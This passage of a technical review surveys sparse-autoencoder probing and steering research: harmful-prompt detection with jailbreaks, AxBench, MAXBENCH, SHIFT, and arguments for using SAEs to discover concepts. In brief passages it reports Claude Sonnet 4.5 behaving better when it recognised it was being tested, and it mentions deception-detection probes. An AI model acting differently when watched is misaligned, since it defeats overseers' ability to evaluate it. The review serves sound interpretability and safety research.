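The dataset had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts. When the disguises varied in strength, the weaker ones went into the training data, which made the final test harder.

The team tried max-pooling over the whole prompt and using only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. The two worked about equally well. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harm at that token, which would explain why max-pooling helped less here than in Anthropic's test on biological weapons.

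### One feature, several features and the whole reconstruction

The raw-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data, although the best feature from a retrained dictionary sometimes nearly matched the raw-activation probe on the out-of-distribution prompts.

Smith and colleagues then allowed the SAE probe between 2 and 50 features. They chose these either by the difference in average strength between harmful and harmless prompts or with an L1-penalised regression, with similar results. Five features closed most of the gap to the raw probe. About 20 were enough to fit the training set, and the SAE probe was then also almost perfect on new prompts from the same distribution. But it lost more accuracy than the raw probe when the datasets and jailbreaks changed, although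 the team had predicted the opposite.

An SAE probe can fail because its few features are the wrong ones, or because the dictionary never captured the relevant information at all. To look for the second problem, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. The activation x is the reconstruction x̂ plus an error e, so for any probe direction w:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A probe on x̂ has as many inputs as a probe on x and can use every active feature at once, without anyone having to select features. If it does worse than the probe on x, the cause is the missing term e, the part of the activation that the SAE left out. In the earlier example, the SAE reconstructed the dog headline's activation (0.9, 0.1) as (0.8, 0). If sarcasm showed up only in the second coordinate, no probe on the reconstruction could detect it in that headline.

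The table shows how much performance the probe lost when it used the reconstruction.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, like the team's other results, the original SAE lowers the out-of-distribution AUC from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe with the SAE then ranks about one in 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the raw probe. The dictionary kept nearly all the information needed to separate HarmBench from Alpaca but lost some that was useful for classifying unfamiliar prompts.

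### Training on chat data

The team suspected that it had trained its SAEs on the wrong kind of text. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations on ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, so they might lack features specific to real conversations.

Smith and colleagues tried using conversations both to train new SAEs from scratch and to fine-tune the existing ones. Both methods helped by about the same amount, so they used fine-tuning for the main results because it took less compute. They estimate that it closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the raw probe. It helped the probe on the full reconstruction much less, reducing the out-of-distribution loss by only about a fifth.

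Further changes made no clear difference. The team reset some of the features to random values before fine-tuning, in case the old features left no room for new ones. They also added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data, which should have helped if the problem was that the SAE had never seen such prompts. Smith and colleagues found this lack of effect curious and thought their setup might be too noisy to show small improvements.

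### Question marks, and how good the raw probe really is

The SAEs were more useful for checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling Alpaca from HarmBench responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team also found differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

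This cleaning also helped the raw probe, which could otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, though Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults that way. An SAE can also help check data meant for a different model, because the fault is in the data.

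Later studies suggest that such shortcuts are common and that raw probes do not typically score 0.999. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of malicious prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets, but they flagged at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench, and in some cases almost none. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8–37% of the altered ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the altered versions of HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes classified 83–100% as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the style of the malicious prompts as well as, or instead of, their harmfulness.

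Part of the difference from DeepMind's result comes from how the studies measured success. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a cut-off, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another. The paper's probes also flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. DeepMind's training data included prompts like these, which may have trained its probe to ignore alarming words.

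But cut-offs cannot explain all of the probes' weakness on new datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) held out each of 13 benchmarks in turn and measured AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. On Llama 3.1 8B, a raw probe reached an AUC of only 0.81 on HarmBench. Adding a short instruction to classify the request, and reading the activation at the end of that instruction, raised this to 0.91. These studies weaken DeepMind's conclusion that linear probes are excellent at this task, but they give no reason to think that SAE probes would have done better.

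### Does sparse probing test the dictionary?

Sam Marks copied an exchange with Nanda from X into the comments on the post. Nanda said that people had originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent them crisply and break activations down completely. Nanda still considered the first hope promising and said the experiment tested the other two, since a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have worked better.

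Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE split activations perfectly and completely into understandable features, probes on a few of those features might not generalise substantially better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiment tested a claim about classification, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Marks saw only weak arguments for that claim in the first place. If it is false, the lesson applies to interpretability in general and not just to SAEs.

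Nanda's reading requires that harmful intent, as these datasets define it, is a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues concede that it may not be. The raw probe's near-perfect performance does not show that it is, because the probe's direction could be a weighted mixture of a hundred different concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own slightly different notion of harmful intent, which agrees with the benchmark labels most of the time. An SAE that accurately captured this notion would still perform worse than a probe trained on the labels. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse.

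Marks's argument works less well against the claim of completeness. A perfect dictionary would not have done substantially better than the raw probe, which scored 0.999, but the SAEs did worse. A dictionary with nothing missing would rebuild the activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would match the raw probe. The measured loss of 0.048 is therefore evidence that these dictionaries were incomplete in a way that mattered for the task, however complicated harmful intent may be. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction counts against SAEs in particular.

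This experiment is less informative about whether the features are crisp. The probes on a few features may have failed because the features were blurred, because relevant directions were missing, or because detecting harmful intent requires many concepts. Smith and colleagues also point out that the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the meaningful ones. They guess that several of these explanations are true.

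In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes using artificial data where they knew the true concepts. They tested on combinations of concepts that had not occurred in training. Given the true dictionary, an algorithm that solved for the feature strengths separately for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly. SAEs did worse. The same algorithm also did worse when given the SAEs' learned dictionaries, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Linear probes that were perfect on the training distribution could also fail on the new combinations.

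This gives Nanda's expectation some support, since a correct decomposition did help with unfamiliar data. It also suggests that the problem is in how SAEs learn their dictionaries, which might be fixable. But the artificial task was to detect one of the true concepts, and it is unclear whether harmful intent is a single concept in the same way.

Nanda replied to Marks that a result slightly below the raw probe's would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap meant the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. Which explanation is right matters little to someone choosing a monitor. Marks still thought the team had picked a task where interpretability had little chance of helping. The DeepMind experiment selected features statistically, whereas a fairer test would let people use their understanding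 of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use, including when they have no labels for a concept they want to exclude.

### Lower priority for SAE research

Smith and colleagues say that the probing result alone would not have changed the team's direction. Other groups had also reported that SAEs did poorly at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that raw probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. SAEs were also known to miss some concepts and to have features that often failed to activate when they should. The few successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

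The team therefore gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and turned to other work, including comparisons between models and studies of models trained to deceive. It still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, and advised researchers who continued working on them to study the failures of SAEs instead of making small improvements to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

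In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* used this episode to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks from the start. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing what this would allow anyone to do. It had also predicted that interpretable classifiers would be more robust, but now judged this largely false, though it considered the Rakuten detector an interesting counterexample. Google DeepMind still described SAEs as "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but recommended building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

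Its main example was a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Despite the work that had gone into SAEs, they did not beat that vector.

The team kept making SAEs. Later that month, Google DeepMind released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Each SAE trained on a base model came with a version fine-tuned for the chat model, as the team had recommended in its March post. The new dictionaries were also trained with a penalty on features that fire very often. The team had tested this penalty in the same post because many such features were hard to interpret.

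## Detection test: one feature per named concept in AxBench

Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team both used labelled examples to choose the features for their SAE probes. If a dictionary's features already have labels, a user might not need any examples. Someone who wants a dog detector could search the labels on Neuronpedia, take the matching feature and measure how strongly it activates. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on hundreds of concepts. Features picked by their labels were poor detectors, with an average AUC of 0.695. Features picked with labelled examples reached 0.917, still slightly behind the simplest methods that use raw activations.

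AxBench also measures steering, and the main replies to it concern steering.

### Concepts, texts and methods

Wu and colleagues used two layers each from Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the Neuronpedia labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept came with the feature it labeled. A real user would have to find a feature for their concept, which may match several labels loosely or none at all.

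A language model then wrote texts for each concept. The positive texts answer an ordinary instruction and include the concept, while the negative texts answer without it. The test set also has hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts.

The main methods compared were:

- SAE, the strength of the feature whose label is the concept, with no use of the training texts;
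- SAE-A, the strength of whichever single feature has the highest AUC on the training texts;
- difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the negative training texts from that of the positive ones and measures new activations along the resulting direction;
- a linear probe;
- ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper, which trains one direction for detection and steering together;
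- prompting, which asks a language model whether the concept is present;
- bag of words, a classifier that sees only which words a text contains and uses no activations.

The methods that work on activations score every token, and the highest score counts for the whole text.

### One concept from description to score

For example, feature 172 in the 131,072-feature dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B has the Neuronpedia label "terms related to rental, leasing, and financing of equipment and vehicles", written by GPT-4o-mini. AxBench uses that label as the concept. The text-writing model produces answers that mention renting things, along with ordinary answers and hard negatives such as "a new lease of life". The SAE method then scores each text by the highest strength of feature 172 on any token. SAE-A instead uses whichever feature in the dictionary best separates the training texts, regardless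 of its label.

The eight test texts and all the strengths below are made up.

| Text | Concept present? | Feature 172 | Feature found by SAE-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| hiring a van to move house | yes | 12 | 8 |
| leasing a tractor | yes | 9 | 7 |
| a marquee hired for a wedding | yes | 0 | 5 |
| a drill borrowed for a daily fee | yes | 0 | 3 |
| "a new lease of life" | no | 4 | 4 |
| a soup recipe | no | 0 | 0 |
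| how photosynthesis works | no | 0 | 0 |
| a chess opening | no | 0 | 0 |

Pairing each positive text with each negative text gives 16 pairs. Feature 172 ranks the van and the tractor above all four negatives, which makes eight correct pairs. The marquee and the drill each score below the "lease of life" and tie with the other three negatives. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so these two texts add 1.5 each. Feature 172 therefore has an AUC of 11/16, about 0.69. The other feature ranks every pair correctly except the drill and the "lease of life", so its AUC is 15/16, about 0.94.

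Neuronpedia has a second label for feature 172, "loan, owned, trial agreements", generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If the benchmark had started from that label, the texts would have been about loans and free trials, and the same feature would probably have had a different AUC. The SAE score therefore depends on both the feature and its label.

### The cost of trusting the label

The table gives the average AUC over the 500 concepts at each layer.

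| Method | Needs labelled texts? | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | yes | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Prompting | no | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | yes | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
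| Bag of words | yes | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| SAE | no | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

The SAE scores 0.247 below difference of means. Using labelled texts to choose the feature closes about 90% of that gap, leaving 0.025. Most of the SAE's shortfall is therefore due to the choice of feature. The dictionaries usually contained a single feature that separated the texts well, but it was often not the one with the matching label. Luck in searching a large dictionary cannot explain much of the improvement, because the scores come from texts that were not used in the search.

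Better labels might help, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality limits their comparison. A label can be wrong, or broader than the feature, in which case the feature may miss some instances of the concept the label describes. The benchmark does not distinguish between these cases.

The remaining gap has limited importance because SAE-A needs labelled texts, which gives up the main convenience of the dictionary. A user with 144 labelled texts can quickly compute a difference of means without an SAE and get a slightly better detector. A user with only a description can't use SAE-A and has to choose between the labelled feature, which scores 0.695, and a prompt, which scores 0.929. If the model is already processing the text, running a feature takes much less compute than running a prompt, but the feature's low accuracy makes that saving hard to use.

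The bag of words scored almost the same as SAE-A, and higher at two of the four layers. Vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of the positives, even with the hard negatives in the test set, because a model asked to write texts that include a concept tends to name the concept or use words associated with it. AxBench therefore provides little evidence about detecting concepts that can't be identified from vocabulary, such as whether the writer is lying.

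Wu and colleagues also released dictionaries as large as an SAE's, built with difference of means and ReFT-r1. Each direction was trained for a concept named beforehand, so researchers can search these dictionaries as they would an SAE's, without having to match features to concepts. However, the dictionaries can contain only concepts that a person or an earlier SAE has already supplied.

### Steering, and why prompting wins

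In the steering task, the model answers an instruction, and the method has to work the concept into the answer. A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept is there (c), whether the answer follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study with the same scoring rule, includes two outputs that show how this works. With a "China" feature turned up, Gemma described the sights of Beijing when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.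 That answer got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

These are AxBench's scores for the 9B model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
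| SAE-A | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The task favours prompting because Google trained these models to follow instructions, and "include this concept in your answer" is an instruction. A prompted model can also place the concept where it fits naturally, whereas a steering vector pushes the activations the same way whatever the question is. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and damage lowers two of the three scores.

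Selecting features with labelled texts substantially raised the detection AUC but did not improve steering. A feature that reliably fires when a concept is present does not necessarily make the model write about that concept.

### Features that respond and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, made this distinction measurable. They first project a feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens, and take the 20 tokens that it promotes most. They then compute two scores. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among those 20. The *output score* comes from an intervention. Starting from the neutral prompt "In my experience,", they turn the feature up by a large factor and check how probable the best-placed of the 20 tokens becomes:

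output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately does not bring the concept into the text, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to the right strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

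Arad and colleagues sampled about 6,800 features, 100 from each layer of the 2B and 9B models, and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model and discarded features with low output scores. With a threshold of 0.1, the average rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, which they call a two- to threefold improvement. The layer 31 average is above ReFT-r1's 0.401 but well below LoReFT and prompting.

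That comparison is with AxBench's published scores, and part of the improvement did not come from the selection. Their rerun without any filter gave 0.293 and 0.387, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible, and they used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Selection improved steering 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31 over their own unfiltered scores. Concepts whose feature failed the threshold still lack a good feature, and the filtered averages leave them out, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts.

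Arad and colleagues ran no detection test, so their result doesn't change AxBench's detection scores. If anything, it suggests that one feature will not work for both detection and steering. A low input score does not prove that a feature is a bad detector, since the feature could respond to a concept through words other than those it promotes. But selecting a feature for its effect on output doesn't ensure that it fires when the concept appears.

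Selecting features by correlation has limits for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Dictionaries often split a concept into several narrower features, and the paper finds that features whose directions resemble a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. It therefore suggests adding these split features to the highest-scoring ones.

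### Choosing the label after the feature

Jørgensen and Hansen published their reply in May 2026 with the subtitle "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". They suspected the automatic labels, so they replaced them with human labels. Their data were posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and counted the post as positive if that share passed a threshold. They then compared these predictions with the tags, using an F1 score adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. The adjustment scores each feature as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so false alarms lower the score a lot.

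They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the steering scores for Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score.

When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got results largely consistent with AxBench's, so the low scores there were not simply due to its judge or its texts. Features from their own procedure steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the procedure found better features as well as better names. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising given the importance Arad and colleagues gave it.

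The results are weaker than the title suggests. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved with the simpler labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with the public SAEs. Their test also differed from AxBench, which starts with a concept and measures how well a method can steer towards it. They instead searched for the best-matching pairs of features and tags and tested the top 50. This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not whether there is such a feature for a particular concept a user has in mind.

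The matching step is a kind of detection, and it is consistent with the SAE-A result that using labelled data finds better features than using automatic labels. But the paper does not compare these features with probes or any other detector, so it provides no evidence against AxBench's ranking for detection.

Jørgensen and Hansen found a problem that affects all the steering scores. The judge gave several answers 0 for the concept even though the concept, or something close to it, was present. One was a code comment in Spanish, produced by turning up a "Spain" feature. A small trial with Danish students gave no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods, so the ranking of methods may still be correct even if the absolute scores are too low.

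### Concepts with many values

A concept such as "days of the week" has seven values, and a dictionary may give each its own feature. A detector that uses only one of these features can score poorly even if the feature is accurate. Suppose a Monday feature fires on every text that mentions Monday and on nothing else, and the seven days are equally common. As a detector for "mentions a day of the week", it fires on one positive in seven and gives the rest the same score as the negatives. Its AUC is therefore 1/7 + 6/7 × 0.5, or about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The sum of seven such features, one for each day, would have an AUC of 1.

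Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied concepts of this kind in *MAXBENCH*, but only for steering. They tested animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years on four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A good representation of "animals" should make the model write only about animals, and about many kinds of them. To test this, they drew 30 random points from each method's representation for every test prompt, moved the model's activations towards each point and scored the resulting text. They added a diversity score to AxBench's three scores, each from 0 to 2, and took the harmonic mean of all four.

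The SAE method used up to 16 features whose activity best matched the presence of the concept, and drew points from the space spanned by their directions. The other methods included single directions and *affine subspaces*, which are flat regions that need not pass through the origin. For days of the week, another method fitted a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days. The scores for days of the week were as follows:

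| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, several features | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means, affine subspace | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The SAE did about as well as a single direction on three of the models and worse on the smallest. Affine subspaces did much better on all four. The curve scored 1.93 on the 27B model when it had all seven days, the best of any method. On Gemma 3 1B, the SAE averaged 0.99 across all six concepts, and the affine subspaces averaged between 1.54 and 1.59. Prompting was weak on this small model but beat the other methods overall on the larger ones, which fits the idea that prompting relies on the model's ability to follow instructions.

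Appapogu and colleagues found that much of the advantage of affine subspaces came from their centre, so the SAE's failure does not by itself show that it had cut the concepts into pieces. The affine methods sampled points around the average activation for the concept, while the SAE's space was centred on zero. On Gemma 3 1B, sampling around that average in random directions scored 1.39, well above the SAE. The other affine methods also got worse when the researchers moved their centre to zero. On the larger models, random directions did much worse, so the choice of directions mattered there too.

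A constant centre matters less for detection, because adding the same amount to every text's score does not change how the texts rank. The Monday problem remains, but a user with labelled texts can avoid it by combining several features, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with up to 128.

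## The 2025 argument for keeping dictionaries for discovery

By the spring of 2025, SAEs had lost to simpler methods on the 113 labelled datasets, on harmful requests and in AxBench, yet researchers kept publishing new uses for them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, explained this in June of that year by a difference in tasks. Their argument has three premises:

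1. The negative results concern named concepts. In detection, in steering and in unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a topic), the user supplies the concept.
2. The positive results concern unnamed concepts. The main examples are generating hypotheses from collections of text and explaining how a model completes a task, such as planning a rhyme.
3. There are reasons to expect this pattern. An SAE loses some of the information in the activation, simpler methods cannot list candidate concepts, and people can check a discovered concept without relying on the feature that suggested it.

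They conclude that researchers should use SAEs to discover concepts and other methods to act on concepts they can already name. Neel Nanda had similarly said in the exchange with Marks about DeepMind's results that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery. He was unsure whether discovery should be the field's main focus.

### Less information, but perhaps fewer labels

The point about information rests on a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. If x is an activation, Y is a label and z is anything computed from x, then

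I(z; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. An SAE computes its features from the activation and its reconstruction from the features, so neither can contain more information than the activation about whether a headline mentions dogs. With unlimited labels and no restriction on the classifier, classifying from the raw activation will therefore work at least as well as classifying from the features or the reconstruction.

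Peng and colleagues go slightly further and infer that the SAE has *less* information for detecting a concept. That need not be true of every concept, because what the SAE drops may be irrelevant to some of them. In DeepMind's test, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction performed almost as well as one on the original activations, except when the prompts differed in kind from the training data.

Real classifiers are also restricted, and for them the inequality can fail. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define the information that this family can use:

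I_V(x → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | x)

H_V(Y | x) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without x. An encrypted message holds the same information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message gives that reader a great deal of usable information, although it adds none in the usual sense.

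An SAE can have a similar effect because its encoder is not linear. Suppose that every headline contains either exactly one of the three concepts from the earlier worked example (dogs, questions and money), at strength 1, or none of them. The task is to detect headlines that contain any of the three. The three concept directions add up to zero, so a linear probe's scores for the three kinds of headline average to its score for headlines with none. At least one kind must then score no higher than the headlines with none, and if the kinds are equally common, the best possible AUC is 2/3. The encoder gives each kind a strength of 0.9 on its own feature and gives headlines with none a zero on all three, so adding up the three features gives an AUC of 1.

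This example contradicts a commenter on DeepMind's post, who argued that because SAE features are basically linear, an SAE probe can learn only some of what a linear probe can. But the example doesn't show an advantage over every baseline, since a small neural network on the raw activation could also solve the task. Kantamneni and colleagues included such a network in their comparison.

The number of labels matters too. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied learning problems in which only a few of n inputs are relevant. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples that logistic regression needs grows only with log n. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives the same predictions however one rotates the input space. Ng proved that any method with this property needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least linearly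 with n, even if a single input decides the label. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 version kept a low error with 1,000 inputs, while the L2 version's error approached 50%, the error rate of guessing.

An L2 probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 inputs. A dictionary may have 131,072 features, but the logarithm of that count is only about a fifth larger than for a dictionary of 16,384. If one or a few features match the concept, an SAE probe could therefore need fewer labels than a raw probe, even though it has less information. Tyagi and Heimersheim justify the L1 penalty on their SAE probes by assuming that only a few features are relevant to a concept. Ng's results show how the number of labels needed grows, not how many a particular probe needs, and L2 probes may need far fewer labels on real activations than in the worst case.

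Information loss therefore does not explain why SAE probes gave no average gain in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments when labels were scarce. Selecting features from so few labels is difficult, and the features may also not have matched the concepts closely enough.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) suggests that dictionary features match known concepts poorly, at least in small dictionaries. The study used labels to select the best detector among 1,024 SAE features, then did the same among the coordinates of a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the raw activations. The SVD coordinates had the higher AUC in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. These settings cover only nine model-task pairs, each at two levels of sparsity.

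*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for the Qwen language models, reports a more favourable result. Its toxicity classifier kept about 99% of its performance when the researchers used only 10% of the labelled data to choose the features, so a small set of labels can be enough to find useful features. However, the comparison is between two versions of the same SAE classifier, so it does not show that a raw probe would have needed more labels.

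### A list of candidates

An SAE helps discovery mainly by supplying a list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues stress that the candidates have to be precise, because a "rabbit" feature that fired on all animals would be poor evidence that a model had planned to end a line with "rabbit".

Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be most useful where text predicts an outcome better than the factors people have thought to list. Such a gap suggests that existing theories leave something out, but a researcher cannot tell what by reading a vector of several thousand numbers. An SAE turns the vector into concepts the researcher can read. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find which parts of a court hearing influence a judge's bail decision, which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare, and what influences a language model that helps make hiring decisions.

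This gives SAEs an advantage over a probe for a named concept, but other methods can produce lists too, so whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery depends on how they compare. Topic models and clustering sort texts into groups, and one can prompt a language model to propose concepts from a sample of headlines. Another option is to train an ordinary probe on the outcome itself and read the texts it scores highest, much as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they looked for faults in datasets. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs produced better hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases and prompting. Another commenter on DeepMind's post, who also saw SAEs as useful for generating hypotheses, compared them to clustering and thought it unclear whether they were better than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

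### What later checking catches

SAE features are often unreliable, but Peng and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for discovery, because a hypothesis can be tested without the feature that suggested it. If a feature suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, someone can label new headlines for surprise and test the claim directly. A feature that fires on only half of the surprising headlines would miss half of the cases if used for detection, but it does no harm in this test, which relies on the new labels instead.

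The check works well against false findings. Suppose 20 concepts affect clicks and the dictionary leads the editor to 15 candidates, of which 10 are real. Careful labelling removes the five false candidates and leaves 10 correct findings, but the editor can't tell from the result that the search missed 10 other concepts.

Unreliable features also make such misses more likely because they weaken the pattern the editor searches for. If surprise occurs in 10% of headlines and its feature fires on a random half of them and nowhere else, the feature's correlation with clicks is about 31% lower than that of surprise itself. Among thousands of candidates, that drop can keep the feature off the shortlist, and then nobody will label headlines for surprise.

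Measuring what a discovery method misses requires concepts that are known to be present. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a vision model. It withholds a set of labelled object classes from the SAE's training, then measures *coverage*, the share of those classes that at least one feature detects well enough. Labels therefore help test a discovery method, even though the method itself does not need them. Good coverage of familiar objects is only indirect evidence about how well the method finds concepts nobody has thought of.

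The missed concepts are probably the rarer ones. In their later theory of atomic features, Peng and colleagues derive that a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common concepts in its training data first. Someone who finds a sign of deception with an SAE can confirm it by other means, but an SAE search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Marks notes that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. Checking an SAE's findings cannot provide such an account, because it does not reveal what the SAE missed.

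### A named concept without labels

The division into known and unknown concepts leaves out concepts that a user can name but has no data to isolate. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created an extreme example using a training set of short professional biographies that contained only male professors and female nurses. The profession labels matched gender exactly, so a classifier could predict them perfectly by learning gender instead of profession.

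They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then applied a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). For every SAE feature, they estimated how much the classifier depended on it:

effectᵢ = (loss with zᵢ set to 0) − (loss with zᵢ unchanged)

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Running the model once for every feature would be slow, so the researchers approximated each feature's effect from gradients. This gave 67 important features. They looked at the texts on which each one fired and the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set those features to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

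The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For gender, 50% is ideal because the classifier's answers are then unrelated to gender. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck (a method that uses named concept vectors) | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
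| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
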